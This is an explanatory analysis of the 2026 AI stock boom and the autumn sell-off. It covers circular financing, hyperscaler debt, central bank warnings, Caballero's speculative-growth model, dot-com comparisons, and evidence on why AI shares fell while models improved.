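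The clearest case of a misleading price is from March 2000, when the network equipment maker 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, who would get about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share they held. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143, but it closed at $82. Investors could have got Palm shares for less by buying 3Com, but pessimists couldn't bring Palm's price down because too few of its shares were available to borrow and sell.

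This mechanism is unlikely to distort NVIDIA's price much, because investors can easily borrow its shares. It matters more for Anthropic, which put only about 8% of its shares on the market. Owen Lamont, who studied the Palm case with Richard Thaler and now manages investments at Acadian Asset Management, regards a wave of new shares as a sign of overpricing. Daily Maverick's *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) quotes him saying that every stock market bubble he knows of had such a wave. A company's owners have good reason to sell shares when they think buyers are paying too much.

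Investors also tend to expect recent gains to continue. Greenwood and Shleifer compared six surveys covering 1963 to 2011 and found that investors expected the highest returns after shares had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be low. Such expectations can make prices rise more than good news justifies. Suppose news justifies raising the growth forecast for the $100 share from 5% to 5.5%, which makes it worth $114. If investors take the 14% gain as a sign of still faster growth and raise their forecast to 6%, the price reaches $133 without any further news.

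Index funds also buy shares without making any forecast. They hold every company in an index in proportion to its market value. Suppose one company makes up 4% of the index and its price doubles while the others stay the same. Its share of the index rises to 7.7%, so it receives $7.70 of every $100 that savers put in, instead of $4. Every other company also receives money in proportion to its size, so in theory all prices should rise by the same percentage. But Hao Jiang, Dimitri Vayanos and Lu Zheng argue that the largest companies gain most, because few investors will risk betting against a very large company on the scale needed to correct its price.

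New shares can push prices down even when the outlook for AI has not changed. Many funds keep a fixed percentage of their money in shares, so they have to sell other shares to buy a large new listing. Early owners add to the supply later, once they are free to sell. Daily Maverick reports an estimate from the investment firm GMO that sales of this kind could lower US share prices by 15% to 20% over 30 months. GMO expects investors to sell about 40% of Anthropic's shares and 35% of SpaceX's. The estimate is uncertain, and companies still buy back about $1 trillion of their own shares a year, which pushes prices up.

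### How one dollar becomes investment, revenue and share value

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, which would run it on NVIDIA's chips. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and NVIDIA up to $10 billion. Suppose that NVIDIA pays in the first $1 billion:

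1. NVIDIA receives $1 billion of Anthropic shares for its cash. It has made an investment, and records neither a profit nor a loss.
2. Anthropic pays the $1 billion to Microsoft for computing. Microsoft reports revenue of $1 billion.
3. Microsoft spends, say, $600 million of it on NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA reports $600 million of revenue and, at its recent margin of 56%, about $340 million of profit.
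4. If investors expect the same sale every year and pay 13 times yearly profit, NVIDIA's market value rises by about $4.4 billion.
5. If the extra computing helps Anthropic raise money at twice the share price, NVIDIA's stake gains another $1 billion.

NVIDIA's original $1 billion investment has produced $1.6 billion of reported revenue at two companies and more than $5 billion of share value, although no one outside the group has yet paid for an AI model. The accounts can be correct, and investors are mistaken only if they treat the chip sale as independent evidence of demand or expect it to recur without further investment from NVIDIA.

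How much this matters depends on how much money comes from outside. Anthropic earned revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the $15 billion that Microsoft and NVIDIA had promised it, so its customers could pay for much of its computing. OpenAI relied more on suppliers. In March 2026, Amazon and NVIDIA together promised it $80 billion, over three times its annualized revenue at the time, although part of Amazon's money was conditional.

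Circular deals also concentrate losses. If a lab runs out of money, a supplier that has invested in it loses both future orders and its stake. NVIDIA also backstops other AI companies, promising to step in if they cannot meet certain obligations. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that this has raised fears of a "Bank of Nvidia" underneath the industry.

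### Borrowing and the central banks' warnings

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centers out of profits. In 2026, most of them had capital expenditure that exceeded the cash their businesses earned, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, a Swedish report on the European Central Bank's November review of financial risks. They have borrowed much of the difference. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies.

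Much of the borrowing is hard to see in the hyperscalers' accounts. A hyperscaler can sign a long contract to use a data center that another company will build. The builder, often a company created for that one project, borrows against the payments it expects to receive. As Ekonomichna Pravda's *ЄЦБ побачив у гонці за ШІ небезпечні паралелі з кризою 2008 року* explains, US accounting rules do not yet require the hyperscaler to record its commitment under such a contract as debt on its balance sheet. The hyperscaler may also guarantee some of the builder's obligations.

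The two central banks seem to measure these commitments differently. The ECB put them at more than $4 trillion in mid-2026, not counting debts already on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. The Bank of England's figure is also more than $4 trillion, but according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* it includes those debts. The banks may have counted different companies or contracts.

Borrowed money makes share prices less reliable as a measure of beliefs because it can force people to sell. Suppose a hedge fund has $20 of its own money, borrows $80 and buys $100 of AI shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund holds $90 of shares but still owes $80, so only $10 is its own. If its lender allows at most $4 of debt for each $1 of the fund's own money, the fund has to sell $40 of shares to cut its debt to $40. That may push the price down further and force other funds to sell, though they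 may all still believe in AI as strongly as before. The Bank of England found that hedge funds cutting their borrowing had amplified the swings in AI shares in autumn 2026.

Companies that borrow to buy chips face another risk. The ECB warned that much of the debt will last longer than the equipment it pays for. If a company borrows for 15 years to buy a chip that earns money for six, it has to pay interest from other income for the remaining nine years, perhaps while also paying for a replacement.

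The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on November 18, says AI valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and warns that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Financing problems or cheaper AI models could upset those expectations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The ECB did not call AI a bubble, but Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) reports that the bank based these parallels on the AI industry's rapid shift to debt.

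Eight days later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after their recent falls. But the falls had so far done little damage to other markets.

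Central banks have to prepare for severe outcomes even when they are unlikely, so their warnings are poor guides to when prices will fall. The Bank of England warned in October 2025 that AI share prices could drop sharply, but the S&P 500 set a record on October 6, 2026. The evidence on debt is more useful than the general remarks about valuations because it shows which companies might have to cut spending or sell assets if the expected revenue does not arrive.

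### How optimism can help create the profits it expects

Caballero (2026) argues in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* that high share prices encourage companies to build, and that what they build changes the economy. An excessive price can therefore fall later and still leave lasting gains. Caballero questions the assumption people make when they call a price a bubble, which is that the company's future profits do not depend on its share price.

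In his model, investment depends on Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of existing equipment to the cost of building more. If a data center costs $10 billion and adds $12 billion to its owner's market value, q is 1.2 and building it is profitable. Companies build faster when q is higher.

In the model, AI equipment also differs from most machines because it can do workers' tasks. When a factory adds machines without adding workers, each new machine is usually less useful than the last. But AI equipment also supplies labor, so over a certain range its return does not fall as companies install more. The range ends when companies run into limits such as the supply of electricity or data.

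As AI does more of the work, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. In this model, they save more of their income as they get richer, so they accept a lower return. AI equipment that was not worth building before can therefore become worth building as the economy gets richer.

Suppose $100 of AI equipment earns $13 a year and loses $10 to wear, leaving a return of 3%. Let K be the economy's total capital stock, and suppose owners require a long-run return of 6% ÷ (1 + K/100). At a stock of 50, they require 4%, so more AI equipment is not worth building. At 100, they require exactly 3%. At 150, they require only 2.4%, and they keep building until the range of constant returns ends. The economy can therefore settle either just below 50, where companies barely use AI, or well above 100, where they use it widely.

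Accurate forecasts cannot move the economy from the lower level to the higher one. The prices that would start the climb make sense only when there is already a lot of capital. Investors have to overestimate the return on AI for a while. The smallest overestimate that can keep the boom going depends on how far the stock is from the tipping point of 100:

smallest overestimate = 3% × (100 − K) ÷ 100

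At a stock of 50, investors have to overestimate what AI equipment earns by at least 1.5 percentage points. This minimum error falls to 0.75 points at a stock of 75 and to zero at 100. Below 50, where companies have not yet started using AI equipment, it stays at 1.5 points.

Investors learn from disappointing results, so the error shrinks over time. Caballero's formula for the error after t years is x₀ ÷ (1 + ht), where x₀ is the initial error and h measures how quickly investors learn. The table uses an initial error of 3 points and compares slow learning (h = 0.25) with fast learning (h = 1). It assumes for simplicity that the stock grows 10% a year during the boom.

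| Year | Capital stock | Smallest overestimate needed | Overestimate with slow learning | Overestimate with fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 1.50 points | 3.00 points | 3.00 points |
| 1 | 53 | 1.42 points | 2.40 points | 1.50 points |
| 2 | 58 | 1.26 points | 2.00 points | 1.00 point (boom ends) |
| 4 | 70 | 0.89 points | 1.50 points | – |
| 8 | 103 | 0 | 1.00 point | – |

If investors learn slowly, the economy passes the tipping point by year eight, while they are still too optimistic. Share prices later fall back as the error fades, but the equipment earns enough for its owners to keep replacing it. If investors learn quickly, they lose too much of their optimism by the second year. Prices drop suddenly, companies stop replacing much of their equipment, and the economy drifts back to its starting point.

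In this model, optimism is only partly self-fulfilling. Investors never receive the extra return they expected, even if the boom succeeds. Interest rates rise during the boom because companies compete for money to invest. If the boom succeeds, the economy has more capital, interest rates end up lower, and AI equipment is worth owning at a lower return. The high bond yields of late 2026 fit this account, but the oil shock and inflation could also explain them.

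Caballero presents his numerical examples as illustrations and does not estimate where the real economy stands, so investors cannot use the model to judge whether a correction in 2026 would be early or late. The result depends on richer owners saving a larger share of their income. Without that assumption, the required return in the example would stay at 6% whatever the size of the capital stock, and temporary optimism would not make the boom last. The model also leaves out debt, which could end a boom through forced sales before investors had learned anything new about the technology.

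### Who bears the loss

In Caballero's model, the owners of capital bear the whole loss. They consume less during the boom to pay for the investment, and then their assets fall in price. Workers' wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails, because the economy never ends up with less capital than it started with.

If the boom succeeds, wages rise, but workers receive a smaller share of total output. Suppose workers initially receive two thirds of an output of 100, or about 67. AI then doubles the effective amount of labor, which halves the workers' share to one third, while output grows to 240. Workers now receive 80, a gain of 20%.

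Real workers have less protection than workers in the model, because a collapse in AI investment could cause a recession and cost them their jobs, which does not happen in the model. Many workers also own shares through pension funds. The ECB warned that large stock market listings can transfer unmeasured risks to less informed buyers, including ordinary savers. If the boom fails, an early investor who sold at the top may have made a large profit at the expense of a saver who bought the shares.

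Debt shifts some of the loss to lenders. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data center with $2 billion of its shareholders' money and $8 billion of loans, and the building turns out to be worth $7 billion. The shareholders lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. But if a hyperscaler has guaranteed the loans, it has to cover that $1 billion, so the loss falls on its own shareholders, who may not have known how large the commitment was.

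### How far the dot-com comparison holds

The AI boom resembles two connected booms of the late 1990s, one in internet companies and one in the telecommunications networks that carried their traffic. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and many of the companies disappeared. The internet still became about as important as the optimists had hoped.

The comparison with the internet bubble is weakest on profits. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the internet, was worth about $555 billion at its peak in March 2000, around 200 times its yearly profit. NVIDIA was worth about 13 times its annualized profit in early December 2026. NVIDIA's price is much easier to justify because it depends on current profits lasting, while Cisco's depended on decades of rapid growth. But a low multiple offers investors little protection if data center construction slows and chip profits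 fall sharply. Many internet companies of 1999 also had hardly any revenue, unlike the largest AI labs.

The comparison is closer on debt. Telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and several of the largest, including Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Equipment makers also lent to their customers. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such loans and guarantees by 2000, and lost heavily when customers could not repay. Hyperscalers are much stronger than those customers were because they have other profitable businesses. The ECB notes that their profits have so far broadly met expectations. Neoclouds and labs with large losses are more like the telecom companies.

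Bond investors seem to have noticed the added risk. Hyperscalers have had to pay higher interest relative to other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. According to Realtid, the ECB suggests that investors may consider the rating agencies too generous.

Unused capacity is the clearest difference so far between the telecom and AI booms. Telecom executives justified their spending by claiming that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, a rate that would multiply it by about 2,000 in three years. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, found that traffic was roughly doubling every year, which would multiply it by only eight over the same period. New equipment also let each fiber carry far more data. By 2002, according to one widely quoted estimate, less than 3% of the installed fiber was in use. In autumn 2026, customers were paying rising rents even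 for old AI chips. But the data centers that could create a surplus are still under construction, so today's shortage is weak evidence about demand in 2029.

If a surplus does appear, a long pause in AI investment would leave much less behind than the telecom crash did. Fiber stays usable for decades, and later owners bought bankrupt companies' networks cheaply and used them for services such as video streaming. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only about 32% of the value is left after four years, though buildings and power connections last longer.

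The wave of stock market listings is as large as in the dot-com years but concentrated in far fewer companies. The ECB expects US listings to raise about $212 billion in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025, and to exceed the dot-com peak relative to the size of the economy. In 1999, more than 400 companies went public, and their shares rose by about 70% on average on the first day. In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic raised most of the money. These few large deals are evidence of enormous demand for capital among the leading companies, but not of the general enthusiasm that let companies without a working business raise money in 1999.

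The ECB also notes that a successful technology can still lead to excess capacity and losses for investors. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and 2001. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the future of online shopping but had to wait about ten years to get their money back.

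## Why AI shares fell in autumn 2026 while AI models improved

In autumn 2026, AI shares fell steeply in the same weeks that AI models made some of their fastest progress. This suggests that share prices depended on more than investors' beliefs about what AI can do. The dates of the largest price moves and the differences between companies help show what else investors were reacting to.

### Prices and progress in the same weeks

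NVIDIA's shares closed at a record high on October 6 and had lost almost half their value by November 20. The closing prices below come from AskTraders' *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Report as CEO Probe Exposes Weak Controls* and City News Service's *Nvidia Surges 31% as Huang Returns, Promises to Be a Better CEO*.

| Date | NVIDIA's closing price | Change since October 6 |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | $239.24 | – |
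| November 20 | $125.53 | −47.5% |
| November 23 | $165.05 | −31.0% |
| December 3 | $150.57 | −37.1% |
| December 4 | $138.81 | −42.0% |

The one-day rise on November 23 was 31.5%, and the fall on December 4 was 7.8%. Bomey reports that the Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the S&P 500 fell 11.6% between October 6 and November 20. South Korea's main share index had more than doubled in the first half of the year on hopes for chip sales. By November 23 it had fallen to half its peak, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia surges 33% after reinstating Jensen Huang, reviving AI trade*.

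Even after these losses, the SOX chip index was up 32% for the year, while the S&P 500 was up 8.2% by December 3, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 12/3/2026* (2026).

AI research was moving quickly at the same time. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI published six papers, dated December 4, reporting that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

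The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings on November 5. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. In interviews and informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this estimate is much less reliable than the benchmark scores.

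Investors could not easily have known this before November. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the speed-up is clear only when the comparison includes unreleased models. Even afterwards, investors saw little of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. But on November 20, the day of NVIDIA's lowest close, METR also published evidence from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were "improving rapidly" in models that anyone could use.

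### Forecast profits rose while share prices fell

A share price equals the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months, multiplied by the forward price-earnings ratio, which is what investors pay for each dollar of that profit. Mint reports that between the end of September and late November, analysts raised their profit forecast for AMD by 23%, but its share price fell 31%. The ratio therefore fell from 44 to about 25 (44 × 0.69 ÷ 1.23). If it had stayed at 44, AMD's share price would have risen 23%.

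NVIDIA's ratio of share price to expected profit per share fell from 25 at the start of the year to 9.8 in late November. At that point, analysts expected a profit of about $14 a share, so at the old ratio the shares would have traded at around $360. Alphabet's ratio fell from 28 to roughly 18 over the same period.

Analysts' forecasts for the next year depend mostly on spending that hyperscalers have already announced. Alphabet and Amazon had both signaled they would raise capital expenditure in 2027. NVIDIA raised its revenue outlook on November 17, three days before its shares reached their low. The ratio depends on what investors expect beyond the next year and on the return they require for waiting.

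Under Gordon's formula, if NVIDIA pays out four fifths of its profit and investors require a return of 10% a year, a price-to-earnings ratio of 25 implies long-run growth of 6.8% a year, and a ratio of 9.8 implies only 1.8%. Investors who still expected 6.8% growth would pay 9.8 times profit only if they required a return of about 15%. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether expected growth fell, the required return rose, or both.

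Investors may also have stopped believing analysts' profit forecasts. If they were still paying 44 times the profit they themselves expected from AMD, they expected 44% less profit than analysts did. Brent Schutte of Northwestern Mutual Wealth Management, quoted in Mint, notes that technology profits collapsed after 2000 and warns against treating forecasts as guaranteed. A falling ratio of price to forecast profit would then reflect doubts about next year's profit as well as later profits.

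### Interest rates

Higher interest rates raise the return investors require, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose by about a percentage point between February and December. If growth stayed the same, raising the required return by one point would lower NVIDIA's ratio from 25 to 19. Rates can explain some of the fall over the whole year, but they don't explain the autumn fall well. The yield peaked on October 7, the day after NVIDIA's record close, and then dropped to about 4.8% while AI shares were falling.

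Higher interest rates probably added to the selling on some days. On October 14, high inflation figures briefly pushed the ten-year yield above 5.30%, and shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell about 15.5%, as Phillips and Peck (2026) report in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. But long-term yields had fallen back by evening, apparently because investors worried about AI were buying safe bonds.

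On November 25, new figures showed annual inflation of 3.8%, which made an interest rate increase more likely. NVIDIA fell 3.9%, but seven of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, according to Bomey's *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (2026). The prospect of higher rates could still have contributed to NVIDIA's fall, because fast-growing companies are more sensitive to rates than most.

The evidence from December 4 is clearer. Weak employment figures lowered the ten-year yield from 5.07% to 5.01%, which should have helped share prices. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that AI shares fell heavily anyway, while more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Something specific to AI must have caused that day's losses.

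### Neocloud debt

Borrowing costs rose much more for heavily indebted AI companies than for the government. Investors can insure a company's bonds against default by buying a credit default swap. By October 15, insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's bonds for five years cost about $1.04 million a year, or 1,038 basis points, up 164% from a year earlier, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026).

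This price implies a probability of default. If bondholders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the insurer loses $6 million. The premium equals the expected loss if the chance of default is about 17% a year, or around 60% over five years. But insurers also charge for taking the risk. If that charge makes up half the premium, the chance of default over five years is a little above one in three.

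CoreWeave was vulnerable to higher borrowing costs. In the second quarter it had revenue of $2.575 billion, more than double the year before, and a net loss of $626 million. It owed about $35.1 billion in loans and bonds and another $16.5 billion in leases. Some of its bonds were yielding more than 15%. If it had to refinance all $35.1 billion at that rate, interest would come to about $5.3 billion a year, half its annualized revenue. It does not have to refinance everything at once, but it also needs to raise more money to keep building.

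Customers were still ordering CoreWeave's compute. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports a Deutsche Bank estimate that the company had more than $100 billion of orders, about two thirds of them from financially sound customers. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global Market Intelligence said demand was not in doubt and pointed instead to how much more cash CoreWeave was spending than it took in.

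Gartner analysts were more pessimistic about the whole industry. They estimated that data center operators would need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030 but that AI revenue would reach only $3.6 trillion, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. They expected more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently.

A lender gets the same interest whether a borrower does well or extremely well, so bond prices mostly reflect the chance of a bad outcome. An investor could expect AI to become far more capable and still refuse to lend to CoreWeave at 10%. Credit stress also threatened NVIDIA directly, because NVIDIA had agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell.

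The timing makes debt a plausible early cause. By October 14 the SOX had fallen for six trading days in a row, almost a month before NVIDIA's change of leadership. Insurance on Oracle's and SoftBank's debt also became more expensive in mid-October, while the ten-year Treasury yield barely changed over the week.

### Elections and export controls

The midterm elections took place on November 3, four weeks after the fall began. Voters supported bans on new data centers in several places, and Democrats made large gains. Fewer new data centers would mean fewer chip sales, but limits on building would also make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, which should reduce the harm to companies that already own them. Neoclouds nevertheless came under heavy pressure later that month. Limits could hurt them too, because they had planned to grow quickly, but concern about their debts explains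 their losses more directly.

Stricter export controls would mainly hurt NVIDIA and AMD, whose chips they restrict. US cloud companies might benefit, because chips that can't be exported would be easier for them to get. Controls therefore explain little of the fall in Alphabet's ratio or CoreWeave's bonds. By December 1 the government had introduced new controls, and NVIDIA's finance chief said the company's growth plans remained intact, according to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026). NVIDIA's shares rose 2.8% that day.

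### NVIDIA's leadership

Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on November 12 and returned on November 23, while US regulators examined the company's accounting.

NVIDIA announced his return shortly before US trading began, so that day's share price gain is an unusually good measure of the leadership crisis's effect. The shares rose $39.52, about 35% of the $113.71 they had lost since October 6. Bomey's figures for November 25 suggest a somewhat larger effect. By then NVIDIA had lost more than $2 trillion in value from its peak, nearly $1 trillion of it since the crisis began. On either measure, more than half of the fall had other causes.

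Andrea Scauri, a portfolio manager at Lemanik, said Jensen Huang's return removed doubts about whether NVIDIA would keep financing its customers. That may be why investors cared so much about one executive, and other companies' share gains on November 23 fit this explanation. CoreWeave rose 22.3%, Micron about 19% and Oracle 12.3%, while AMD, which might have won customers from a weakened NVIDIA, rose only 6.9%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Amazon, which can pay for much of its own building, gained 3.5%, as CNA's *Wall Street jumps back as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* reports.

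Investors who had bet against NVIDIA lost about $12.2 billion on paper that morning, and some may have bought shares to limit their losses. Any such buying probably added little to the price, because these investors had borrowed only slightly more than 1% of the shares available for trading, according to the data company Ortex. Ortex described the rise as a reaction to the news.

### Oversupply and OpenAI's sales

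The fear of too many data centers is hard to test because it isn't tied to a single date. Andy DeVries, an analyst at CreditSights, compared 171 gigawatts of committed capacity with 83 gigawatts of expected new demand. He based the 171-gigawatt figure on announcements by electricity companies, which may count some capacity twice because a developer may approach more than one company about the same project.

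DeVries points out that data center operators could keep rents up by building more slowly, but chip makers would then lose orders. The gap of 88 gigawatts amounts to about $1.1 trillion of spending at the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use. Investors who had counted on only part of that spending would have less to lose. Fear of a surplus fits the rising short-term profit forecasts and falling ratios, because the surplus would appear only after current orders had brought in their profit.

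On December 1, The Information reported that OpenAI was aiming to triple its revenue to more than $100 billion in 2027. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026), the report and calm testimony from Huang in Congress both helped AI shares, and the SOX rose 4.7%. Three days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was missing its internal sales targets. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo that day but finished down 7%, a fall of about 19% from its earlier level.

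On December 4, a reporter also wrote that NVIDIA would delay its quarterly filing, and The Business Times' *Nasdaq slides as Nvidia, OpenAI fuel fresh AI jitters on Wall Street* links the early fall in NVIDIA's shares to that report. But with an hour of trading left, Broadcom had fallen 8.1% and AMD 7.8%, about as much as NVIDIA. Neither company was involved in the filing, so OpenAI's sales are a better explanation for the fall in chip shares as a group. OpenAI is a major customer of both NVIDIA and Oracle, so investors had reason to react.

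### Did investors ignore AI's progress?

Investors seem to have paid attention to what AI could do that autumn, since some prices moved after news about new abilities. On December 3, the price of Bitcoin fell after the US government warned of a security threat that AI companies had discovered. Cybersecurity shares surged the same day, according to finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Dec. 3* (2026). Anthropic's shares reached a record that week, after it published cryptography results from an unreleased model.

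AI progress seems to have hurt some software shares too. Microsoft fell 2.4% on December 1, when most technology shares rose. Analysts at the research site Index Radar said advances in AI had revived fears that AI would replace established software. Salesforce fell 9.2% on December 3, though its weak sales forecast was the more direct cause.

Investors therefore reacted when they could see which companies a new ability would help or hurt. The mathematical results are harder to connect to any company's profits. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not by itself increase chip sales, and NVIDIA's investors may already have expected progress of that kind. The six papers on the Poincaré conjecture are dated December 4, the day NVIDIA's shares fell, but many investors may not have heard of them before trading ended. A falling share price therefore doesn't show that investors thought the results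 unimportant.

### Confidence in AI, doubts about profit

The evidence from autumn 2026 best fits the explanation that investors believed in AI's progress but doubted that it would be profitable. Share prices responded strongly to news about revenue and debt, and shares in companies that relied on borrowed money fell most. Price-earnings ratios fell even while analysts raised their forecasts.

Faster progress could even be bad news for chip makers. METR was confident that Anthropic's models were improving faster for reasons other than a faster increase in training compute. If AI can find better methods by itself, labs might reach a given level of ability with fewer chips than investors had assumed.

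*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so labs have a strong reason to buy more of it when their researchers become more productive. In the paper's formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI. With compute fixed, making progress 1.9 times as fast takes about 3.2 times as much labor. If both inputs grow together, each needs to grow only 1.9 times, and compute accounts for almost half of the speed-up. The exponents come from a simple model and are uncertain, but they show how faster research could raise demand for chips even if training runs grow no faster.

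Some investors also sold for reasons that had little to do with their opinion of AI profits, and such sales lower prices in the same way as sales by people who have lost faith in AI. By the week of November 16, investors around the world were selling shares to raise cash, according to Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank. Hedge funds were cutting their debts, and Anthropic's listing that week took in about $81 billion from the public that investors could have spent on other shares.

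### Models that labs might not release

Investors may instead have believed in the strongest models but doubted that labs could sell them. In a September 12 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month on safety grounds.

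If fear of withheld models had caused the fall, AI shares should have dropped soon after these announcements. But NVIDIA's shares peaked more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. Labs should also have lost more value than chip makers, because a lab that withholds a model loses the sales but still needs chips for research. Yet on December 3 Anthropic's shares were at a record high, while NVIDIA's were still 37% below their peak. However, Anthropic's share price is available only for the last two weeks of the period, and few of its shares could be traded.

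METR's November 5 report may have strengthened this concern by showing investors how much of Anthropic's recent progress was in unreleased models. NVIDIA's shares fell over the next two weeks, but the aftermath of the elections and the leadership crisis came in the same period, so the report's effect is impossible to separate from theirs.

OpenAI's weak sales fit both explanations. The company had an internal model that could solve a famous problem in topology, but the model customers could buy, GPT-6.2, did not impress them. Investors would lower their forecasts of OpenAI's revenue whether they thought that better AI brings in little money or that the best AI will stay inside the lab. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales had surged after OpenAI released GPT-6, which customers liked, in September. This suggests that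 people pay for better models soon after they can use them, and that a lab could lose a lot of revenue by withholding one.
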